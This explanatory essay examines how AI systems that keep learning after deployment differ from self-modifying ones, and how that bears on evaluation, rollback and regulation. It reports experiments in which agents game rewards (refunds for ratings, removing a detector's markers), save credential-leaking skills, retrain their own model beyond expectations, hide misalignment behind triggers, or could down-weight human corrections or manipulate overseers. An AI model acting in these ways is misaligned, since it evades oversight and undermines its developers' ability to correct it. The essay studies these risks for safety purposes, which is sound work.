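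Bingyu Yan and colleagues studied a more deliberate version of the problem in 2026, which So and colleagues mention. In this version, experiences are harmful only in combination, so a reviewer who read the entries one at a time would find nothing wrong.

### Memories and skills that last

A bad lesson in an agent's stored notes can keep affecting its behavior for months. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for an agent changing itself in unintended and harmful ways. They tested it on a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B, which summarized its successful strategies after each of three rounds of repairing software. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memory, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. This increase was smaller than the drop in refusals because the agent often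 tried to help and failed.

In a separate test, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent's answers to ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until a sudden collapse at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This is one run with ten questions, but it resembles the drift that Byrnes fears. The agent learned from an ordinary reward for a bad decision, without anyone attacking it or telling it to give money away.

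Agents can also save skills, which are written procedures for later use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings files to an outside address whenever the team uses Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Such files often contain passwords. The user asks the agent to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard Git scripts, and the agent sets up the leak again.

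To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each sequence had a harmful aim, and nine were related but harmless. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three more harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with different methods of writing skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final three tasks. Saving skills also improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness would probably leave skill saving on.

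In tests on the OpenClaw agent, Mao and colleagues had software inspect each skill when the agent saved it, cut out the unsafe steps, and track the results whenever the agent used it again. Harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The check also removed steps needed for harmless work, so the researchers made a second version that kept more of each skill. That version reduced harm by 16 percentage points and left the agent almost as useful as before.

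All these skills count as learning under the definition of learning as change under a fixed process, because people wrote the method that saves them. Tools are a harder case, since a tool is code that the agent adds to its own harness. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for the first task might be risky in the second. Agents running on eight leading models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in the ages and postcodes. The harm came from keeping the same concept of personal information when the medical records required a different one.

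### Were the failures staged?

Researchers who study these failures usually go looking for them, which matters when interpreting their results. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that change their own harness, ran each agent alongside a copy that couldn't change. Its software rewrote the tasks until it found cases where the changing agent failed and the fixed copy stayed safe. In these selected cases, the changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed copies failed none.

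The fixed copies' failure rate of zero is mostly a product of the search, which was looking for cases where the fixed copy was safe. Across all the tasks the software tried, the changing agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435, or 32%, and the fixed copies failed 833 times, or 24%. Changing therefore raised the failure rate by 8 percentage points rather than 44. Even 8 points may overstate the effect in everyday use, because the software was rewriting the tasks to cause trouble.

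The same objection applies to much of the other evidence. Betley's team chose flawed code, Shao's wrote misleading records, and Mao's made nine of every 21 tasks harmful. The objection applies less to Zhao's agents and to Absolute-Zero, which learned only from harmless material. These last experiments mainly show that a system becomes more willing to do harm when someone asks it to, which matters most for products that strangers can use.

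Some learning makes a system safer. In *SEABench*, 242 tasks went wrong only for the fixed copy and 514 only for the changing agent, though some of the 242 are probably luck. Zhao and colleagues found that agents with past refusals in their memory became safer but also refused some harmless requests. Byrnes allows that an AGI might change for the better, in which case an earlier version with the power to veto its decisions would only hold it back.

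Critics can also argue that the damage is easy to undo. A developer who finds a bad note or skill can delete it. Undoing a change to the weights is less certain, unless the developer restores an earlier version and loses whatever the model has learned since. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the damage, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice.

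But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Rao and colleagues conclude that both the misalignment and the cure depend heavily on superficial features of the data, so the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed. Extra safety training also had little effect when Shao and colleagues tried it with Absolute-Zero. It raised one model's score on a safety test only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original score.

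### What self-modification would add

Learning doesn't look clearly milder than self-modification in the few studies that cover both. Shao and colleagues tested both kinds of change with the same set of requests for harmful code. In an agent system that had redesigned its own workflow, which counts as deeper self-modification, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, or about 31 points. In the coding agent that only gained memories, it fell 45 points. The two agents used different models and started from very different refusal rates, so these results can't show which kind of change is worse. But a developer who banned the redesign and allowed the memories would still have ended up with an agent that refused far fewer harmful requests than before.

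In the selected cases in *SEABench*, agents failed 55.8% of the tests when they could change their tools and skills, 38.8% when they could change their operating instructions, and 37.1% when they could change how their memory worked. The last two kinds of change are deeper self-modification, and a working switch would prevent them. If the developer still let the agent change its skills because that looks like learning, the agent would keep the kind of change with the highest failure rate in this test.

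Learning alone leaves people with the means to repair a system. When Composer learned to exploit a reward, for example, Cursor's staff still controlled that reward and rewrote it. Switching off self-modification mainly prevents a system from taking over that control.

Learning can still weaken the developer's position, because an unchanged test can become less informative. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which common treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger. Their developers would have kept full control of the training and the tests but seen no reason to intervene.

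Learning alone therefore creates most of the danger that a system will behave worse after its release, while the danger that its developers will be unable to correct it comes mainly from self-modification. This applies to the behaviour researchers have measured, such as refusing less, leaking data or giving refunds too freely. Byrnes's larger worry is that months of new ideas could change what a capable system wants, and no experiment has come close to testing that. The longest runs in Zhao's study lasted just over 800 steps, and the agents were still becoming less safe when the runs ended.

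## What does the asymmetry imply for oversight?

Learning and self-modification reach a system in different ways, so the people who oversee it need different checks for each.

### Separate events and diffuse updates

NanoClaw, a program that runs AI agents in isolated environments on a host computer, treats self-modification differently from learning. According to its October 2026 documentation, an agent can change its own environment only by installing software packages or connecting a new tool server. It must request either change, and an administrator gets a message with buttons to approve or reject the request. The host program makes any approved change and restarts the agent. The agent can't write to the source code that runs it. This self-modification feature is optional, and if the owner hasn't installed it, the host discards the requests.

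The agent may edit its memory and standing instructions at any time. Nobody approves these edits, and the software keeps no history of them, so an owner who wants to undo last month's changes has to rely on backups.

Requiring approval works for package installations because each one is a single event that an administrator can refuse beforehand or look up afterwards. Learning rarely happens in separate events like this. Cursor's staff can reject a whole update of Composer, but they can't find the one conversation that taught the model a bad habit and reject only that. To oversee learning, they have to compare what the system does after many updates with what it did before.

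NanoClaw's free edits also go beyond learning. Standing instructions are part of the harness, so an agent that rewrites them is modifying itself in the deeper sense. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether an owner can undo such an edit. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini started with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be decisive and leave out caveats, then repeatedly sent the agent messages from a user who valued speed. The agent could store these messages in memory. Tallam then restored the original instructions but left the memory in place.

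A second model rated the agent's answers to five business problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment request, on a scale from 1 to 7. A high score meant that the agent answered in the decisive style. It scored 2.0 with its original instructions and no memory, 7.0 after the edit and the messages, and 5.4 once Tallam had restored the instructions. The share of the change that survived was

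(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The edit may not have caused the lasting change, because the messages explicitly asked for speed and few caveats, and one asked the agent to remember this. An agent that kept its original instructions throughout might have become just as decisive, but Tallam didn't test that case. Still, a reviewer who compared only the starting and final instructions would have found them identical, although the agent's behaviour had changed a lot.

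Tallam also proposes a score for how much attention each part of a system needs:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how well they can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions that change constantly but are easy to read and restore (μ = 1, c = 0.5, r = 0.95, o = 1) score 0.02. Memory scores 0.61 and trainable weights score 0.90, even though both change less often. Tallam chose these values as illustrations and didn't measure them. The practical advice is to base the pace of review on the deepest part that is changing, and to compare the agent regularly with a fixed record of its earlier behaviour, since edits that each look reasonable can add up to a change nobody approved.

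Reviewing self-modifications one at a time has a similar weakness when there are many of them. In the harness experiments by So and colleagues, deleting a safeguard often looked harmless because another safeguard still prevented the harm.

### Evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that learning during use breaks the practice of evaluating a model before deploying it. A report on a model stays valid only while users get the version evaluators tested.

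The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests before release. Over the next six months, it learns more about exploiting software flaws from talking to security researchers. It also learns that users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so it refuses less. It might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more cautiously than other questions. All this can happen without anyone attacking it. An opinion article in Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, gives a similar example of a model that keeps training on a law firm's work and becomes exceptionally good at finding loopholes, which criminals could then use.

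Constant testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that learns from all its conversations also learns from its tests, and may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test sessions out of the training data.

After a system changes, an old evaluation loses value only as fast as the relevant behaviour shifts, and in the fine-tuning experiments this ranged from hardly at all to a great deal. But the Initiative's argument should also cover memory, which it sets aside because a developer can delete a harmful document more easily than a harmful pattern in the weights. Deleting a document helps only after someone has noticed the problem. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a memory, even though its weights were the same. An evaluation of a frozen model with an empty memory can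 therefore go out of date too.

### Testing before release

Suppose a model updates its weights every hour and a full evaluation takes three days. When the evaluators report, the model is 72 updates past the version they tested. If they then evaluate the current version, that takes another three days, and just before they finish, the latest results describe a version 144 updates old.

The developer could instead collect updates for a week, evaluate the combined version, and release it only if it passes. Users would then always have a tested version, but the model would take longer to benefit from what it learned. Because the evaluation takes three days, the delay would range from about three days for lessons learned at the end of the week to ten days for those learned at the start, with an average of six and a half.

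Smaller batches shorten the wait, but the developer then needs to run several evaluations at the same time.

| Schedule | Longest wait before a lesson takes effect | Age of the latest evaluation, in updates | Evaluations running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release hourly, evaluate afterwards | 1 hour | 72 to 144 | 1 |
| Evaluate weekly batches, then release | 10 days | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluate daily batches, then release | 4 days | 0 | 3 |
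| Evaluate hourly updates, then release | 3 days and 1 hour | 0 | 72 |

Cursor largely avoids the problem by using short tests, which fit into its five-hour cycle along with data collection and training. Automated tests can be that quick, but several rounds of expert questioning about biological weapons can't. A developer could run short tests before every release and keep the full evaluation for larger changes, as long as it could tell which changes were large.

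Waiting also makes training harder. Jackson and colleagues try to train Composer on data from its current version or one very close to it. With older data, they would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If evaluators spend three days on each batch, users spend those days talking to the previous version, so some of the data for the next batch is already out of date.

The weekly schedule also delays repairs. If users discover on a Monday that the model gives dangerous advice about medicines, a correction made through training might not reach them until Thursday of the following week. A developer on this schedule needs a faster way to deal with emergencies.

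Evaluators can also do some of their work before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. This suits a model that stops learning at release. A model that kept learning in public use would have no later stage to trigger a review, so its developer would need some other occasion for one.

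### Correction depends on learning

Freezing a system keeps its evaluation valid, but it also preserves the system's faults. People correct a model mainly by training it further, so a developer who stopped all learning would lose the usual way to fix them.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) base a theory of safety on this. They had already proved the limit on self-modification behind the Two-Gate rule. They call a system "teachable" if it can still take in corrections and apply them to new cases after any series of changes its controls allow. They argue that a safe system has to behave acceptably now and remain teachable later.

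A system can keep running its update procedure while corrections have less and less effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner with two signals, success at its task and human correction. In simplified form, each update might be

change = a × task signal + b × correction

Suppose a system can edit its own update rule, which initially gives human corrections a weight of 1. If corrections tend to lower the system's score, it has a reason to reduce that weight. At a weight of 0.01, people would need 100 times as many corrections to get the same effect. Ordinary tests could miss this change because the system would still do its task well. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described might turn off its own learning for much the same reason.

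Teachability can fail in other ways. A system might simplify its picture of the world until it can't distinguish consent from silence. It would then store each correction about consent as an isolated exception and repeat the mistake in the next new case. Or it might change its gate to reject any edit that would make it easier to correct.

Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to protect the parts that correction depends on. A gate outside the system's control would reject any self-modification that lowered the system's teachability below a set minimum. Developers would also reserve some trainable capacity for corrections, such as a set of adapter weights that ordinary training can't use. To measure teachability, evaluators would apply a fixed batch of corrections and check how much the system's behaviour changed, including on related cases outside the batch. Wang and colleagues accept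 that this protection may reduce performance somewhat.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment gives the theory little support. They trained one small classifier up to a set limit and let another train past it. Accuracy on ordinary test data was similar, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then applied the same corrective training to both. On new correction examples, the first improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044, but the margins of ±0.0039 and ±0.0033 are several times larger than the difference. Neither classifier modified itself; the second only trained for longer under a rule that the researchers had fixed.

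Better evidence comes from research on "loss of plasticity", which Wang and colleagues cite. Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that deep networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience during ordinary continual learning, which involves no self-modification. Locking the update rule would stop a system from deliberately ignoring its teachers, but a developer would still have to test whether corrections worked.

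The theory also assumes that the corrections are right and come from the right people. A model that learns easily from its developer can learn just as easily from someone else. Betley's team could make GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code only because it could still be trained. Developers therefore have to keep corrections effective and control who can make them.

If people have kept an earlier version of a system, they can also discard the unteachable one and train again from the copy instead of correcting it. A developer can usually do this with a model on its own servers, which makes teachability less critical than Wang and colleagues suggest. Teachability matters more if the system has spent months learning things nobody wants to lose, or if it runs on computers the developer can't reach.

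### Version records and rollback

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in April 2025, after an update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

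The release was complete on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty model for roughly four days.

This rollback was fairly simple because OpenAI releases separate, frozen versions. If a model is updated every hour but saved only once a week, rolling it back could lose up to 168 updates. Saving copies more often reduces the loss, but the developer still has to work out which copy came before the fault, and the fault may have developed over several weeks.

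A rollback also has to cover every part that learned. In Tallam's experiment, restoring the instructions had a limited effect because the memory stayed in place. A useful version record therefore identifies the weights, notes, skills, harness and tests that were in use together, so staff can restore them as a set. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned during use, which would help investigators trace faults.

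The system must not be able to change these records. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers its detector relied on. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that developers keep records of agents' actions in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them later. The recommendation covers reinforcement learning before release, but a deployed agent that can access its own logs poses the same problem.

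### Tests triggered by change

A fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when a learning system needs another evaluation, because the system may change a lot one week and hardly at all the next. The Initiative suggests evaluating a model again when it drifts beyond a set limit from the version that passed.

The difficulty is measuring the distance. Counting changed weights would be easy but misleading, since a tiny edit can change behaviour greatly, as Astra's repair of a small model showed. Measuring behaviour is more reliable. For example, a developer could run the same kind of test on each version, using 1,000 harmful requests, and order a full evaluation if the refusal rate fell 2 percentage points below that of the evaluated version. If the evaluated version refused 95%, a 2-point fall would be about twice the typical chance difference between two such tests.

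The developer has to compare the current model with the version that passed, not with the previous update, so that small losses add up to something the test can detect. In the earlier example of a 0.1-point loss per update, the model would reach the 2-point limit after about 20 updates, or a little over four days at Cursor's pace. The developer would also need to allow for false alarms, which become more likely as it runs the test more often.

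Such a trigger works only for behaviour that someone thought to measure. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, so flattery could not have set off a trigger. The Initiative hopes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help. If researchers found the 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check after every batch of updates whether those features still worked. This might give a warning before behaviour changed, but current methods mostly describe a fixed model and can't yet reliably track such features as a model learns.

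### Limits on what a system learns from

Developers can also control the material a system learns from. The Indian Express reports that, for reinforcement learning, OpenAI recommends cleaning up training data with AI agents and manual review, and not rewarding a model for completing a task by cheating. If a model learns from users, its developer could also exclude test sessions and conversations in which someone pressured the model to drop a refusal.

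Such rules remove good lessons along with bad ones. A user who objects to a refusal may be a nurse who needs to know what dose is dangerous, and her complaint would be a useful correction. Composer's updates also use far more text than people can read. Reviewers can check samples and the rules that turn conversations into rewards, but they may still miss a rare harmful pattern.

These limits are easier to apply to an agent's notes, which people can read. NanoClaw could, for instance, require approval for changes to standing instructions while letting the agent edit the rest of its memory freely. Its owners would keep most of the convenience of an agent that remembers their preferences.

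### An earlier version with a veto

Steven Byrnes has suggested that, as a precaution, developers could periodically start up an earlier snapshot of an AGI and let it veto some of the current system's decisions. If the AGI was trying to act ethically when they saved the snapshot but has since changed for the worse, the snapshot might object.

Byrnes thinks this is reasonable and perhaps even a good idea, but he raises two objections. The first is that the later system might learn to trick or manipulate the earlier one. The later system would have months of extra experience, and the snapshot would never learn from being fooled, so a misleading argument that worked once would probably work every time.

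The other objection is that the later system may have changed for the better. In the earlier example, a system learns that an age and a postcode together can identify a patient. A snapshot that still treats only names and phone numbers as personal information might veto the newer system's decision to withhold the age and postcode.

The second problem is less serious if a veto sends the decision to people instead of settling it. A mistaken veto then takes some of the reviewers' time, and they may learn from the disagreement. Developers could also replace the snapshot whenever a newer version passed a full evaluation, though the new snapshot might contain drift that the evaluation missed. Neither change prevents the newer system from manipulating the snapshot. To limit manipulation, a developer could give the snapshot its own access to the facts of each case, so that it doesn't have to rely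 on the newer system's account. The newer system must also be unable to edit the snapshot or the program that enforces its vetoes.

### Whether a working switch gives false assurance

If a developer announces that self-modification is off, customers may assume that the system won't change. They might test it less often, even though it is still learning. OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that good results from one check can lead people to discount a warning from another. Some of its expert testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it because its formal tests and users' reactions were positive.

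A switch may also cover less than its owner thinks. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* details the experiment that TechRadar described, in which the same open model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate ordinary requests into an invented database language but got none of the test queries right. Researchers asked the agent to fix this and gave it access to the application code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. The agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, which also changed the model behind future copies of the agent.

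A rule against modifying "its own" weights might not have prevented this if the agent had treated the model as part of the application. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application. In other experiments, Irregular found that an agent's retraining could make a model memorise sensitive information and reproduce it later, or remove a refusal the model had learned. Even someone who approved the training can't predict all its effects, so the company recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change the model at all and whether the resulting model is fit for use.

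Developers should keep the switch but describe it precisely, because it can give false assurance. Saved versions, logs, triggers and vetoes protect people only if the system can't alter them, so the checks on learning depend on a working switch. The developer should list which parts the system can't change and which still learn, and say which version evaluators last tested and how much the system's behaviour has changed since. Wang and colleagues would have developers include the results of correction tests in a model's published documentation and state there whether the system can edit its own gate.

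## How do existing rules treat systems that keep learning?

Some rules already let a system change after its release without a new approval. These rules don't distinguish learning from self-modification, and permission depends mostly on whether the provider described the change beforehand.

The most developed example is in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that later wants to change the device significantly generally has to apply again. This works for an artificial hip, but the maker of a system that improved with every scan it read would have to apply repeatedly.

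Makers have traditionally avoided the problem by selling "locked" models. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) quotes a definition of a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and doesn't change with use. This is stricter than freezing the weights, because a language model with frozen weights and a growing file of notes may answer the same question differently next month. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) argues that approving only locked systems strongly limits what machine learning could do for patients.

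### Changes planned in advance

For systems that keep learning, FDA uses the predetermined change control plan, which a maker submits along with the device. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version: a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again for each one. Plans are optional, and a maker without one can apply for each change separately.

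Under the 2024 text, the maker states for every change whether software will apply it automatically or people will be involved, whether all devices will get the same update or each hospital's device will adapt to its own patients, and how often updates will happen. The maker also sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It then compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original can reveal a slow decline in performance. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and leaves the device unchanged.

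| Proposed change | What the 2024 guidance provides |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new data of the same kind from the intended patients | Can go into a plan |
| Accept the same kind of scan from another make of machine | Can go into a plan |
| Change the number of layers in the network | Can go into a plan, with a reason for each such change |
| Give the device a new intended use | Can't go into a plan |
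| Make a planned change by a method the plan doesn't describe | Probably needs a new application |
| Change the plan itself | Generally needs a new application |

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient who has received an imaging drug. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly passes over) don't fall below set levels. If retraining makes the system 20% faster and it performs as well as before in the planned tests, the maker can release the new version without asking FDA. But to release a version for a different dose of the drug, the maker has to apply to FDA, because the plan doesn't mention doses and the change could affect safety.

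FDA is more interested in what a change could do to patients, and whether anyone has tested for it, than in which component changed. The table therefore doesn't separate learning from deeper self-modification. A maker can plan to add layers, even though this changes the architecture. Using a system for a new disease might need no change to its code, but it requires a new application.

In one respect, though, the arrangement resembles the protected gates that researchers recommend for self-modifying systems. The maker can change the device under the plan but can't freely change the plan, so the test stays outside the process it controls. FDA also protects the baseline for comparing devices. Many devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the maker of the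 new one must compare it with the version FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise each new device could differ a little from a predecessor that had already changed, and the differences would add up without a review.

### Few plans, and fewer learners

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way to notify users and an impact assessment.

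The figures Eglovitch reports don't separate devices that learn in use from devices that their makers update. The second kind is probably far more common. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after its release, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, and more than 1,500 had FDA authorisation by June 2026.

Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works for a locked device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on data from patients not included in its training. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Like Cursor's coding model, Fibresolve changes only between versions, but far less often.

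A plan can also cover a device that updates itself automatically. FDA says it will consider such plans, suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates, and urges them to discuss the idea with the agency before applying. In the webinar, an FDA official confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices. However, there is little public evidence that any maker has used this option.

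Clinical trials have a stricter convention that comes closer to the LessWrong distinction. Some test digital health programs that learn during the trial which kind of support to offer. The learning algorithm is part of the treatment, so researchers have to specify it in the protocol before they begin. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) therefore recommends fixing the update rule and letting it run without manual changes. In the MiWaves pilot study, the designers chose a simple Bayesian method, which uses a formula to combine earlier beliefs with new data.

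A much simpler formula shows the idea. Suppose a program estimates how often a reminder works as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Before any data arrive, the estimate is 1/2. After 7 successes in 10 attempts it is 8/12, or about 67%, and after 2 successes in 10 it is 25%. The designers can't know the estimate in advance, but they know exactly how the program will calculate it, so they can attribute the trial's results to a known procedure. Knowing the procedure is enough for a program that chooses among a few reminders, because the designers have already reviewed every reminder it could send.

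### The EU's exemption for learning

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring or assessing credit and, according to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), most medical AI. Such a system has to go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it reaches the market. It needs another after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

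Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The American plan is similar. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a common approach in which makers submit their planned changes and may then let a system adapt as long as it follows the described procedure and stays safe and effective.

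Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. This risk comes from learning itself. For example, suppose 10% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease. A hospital's system sends 80% of the first group for testing and 40% of the second, choosing at random within each group. If it records untested patients as healthy, its records will show the disease in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second. Although its update rule was working as designed, a system that learned from those records would estimate that the second group was half as likely to have the disease, and might send even fewer of them for testing.

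The duty clearly covers this hospital, but it's less clear whether it covers an assistant that gradually refuses fewer harmful requests because users reward it for being helpful.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and the later one for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

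### Describing what a learner will become

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* treats the American plan as the central regulatory mechanism for every kind of adaptation, from ordinary fine-tuning to agents that evolve by themselves. That seems too hopeful, because the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, all of which the maker can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

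A maker of lung software can meet those conditions because the software has one job and its mistakes are easy to define. A general assistant has no such limits, so its provider can truthfully write that it will "improve through feedback from users" whether it becomes better at finding bugs or at breaking into computers. If an assessor accepts descriptions that broad, the exemption covers almost anything, but if the assessor wants a list of every new skill, an open-ended learner can't qualify, because it is meant to acquire skills nobody listed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give.

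A provider could describe limits instead of results. It might keep the update process fixed, as the clinical trials do, and promise to withdraw any version that refuses less than 95% of a set of harmful requests. This works only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure, as OpenAI's trouble with flattery showed. A measurable limit is also harder to apply when the test data change along with the model, because a better score may only mean that the new cases are easier.

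If a device adapts separately to each hospital, a hundred hospitals could have a hundred versions after a year, all under one authorisation, and a fault in one might not appear in any other. The FDA asks makers to explain which local conditions justify a local change. A general assistant that keeps notes on each user creates the same problem with millions of versions.

### Thresholds that count computation

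The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, partly by how much computation went into training them. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its provider.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, though this threshold is indicative. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the provider's existing duties continue.

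The one-third test is practical because a company can estimate its computation before it starts, and because a small firm that fine-tunes a model doesn't take on duties meant for a large company. But the test is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would fall far below a third, as would GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model, which involved no training.

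Whether a computation threshold accounts for learning after release depends on which operations the law counts. In the AI Act's preamble, the total covers computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as initial training and fine-tuning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Suppose a developer releases a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, then updates it every five hours, using 10²² operations each time. By California's method, the model reaches the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months. If only operations before release counted, the total would remain at 9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, however many updates followed.

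Any count of training computation misses changes to an agent's notes, skills or harness, because these involve no training. In Shao and colleagues' study, memory led the coding agent to refuse far fewer harmful requests, but that memory would add nothing to the count. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. An annex lists the model's ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and its access to tools among the factors to consider. This approach suits a learning system better than a fixed threshold does, but it requires someone at the Commission to notice that the system has changed.

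### Human approval for self-improvement

The rules so far apply to products. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a proposal aimed directly at self-improvement. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines" for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies.

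That wording covers successor systems, which a switch inside one system doesn't restrict. The word "assistance" would also rule out a fully automated process, even if a person had approved it at the start.

A rule that requires approval before an agent can "improve itself" would cover even saving a useful note, and nobody wants to approve every note. Exempting learning would require a line between learning and self-modification, which has proved hard to draw. Rule-makers could instead do what regulators do and require approval for any change outside a plan that people have already reviewed. An agent could then take notes freely but would need permission to rewrite its harness, unless the plan allowed it.

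The Beijing statement is not binding. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It doesn't require anyone's approval before a model improves itself or helps build another.

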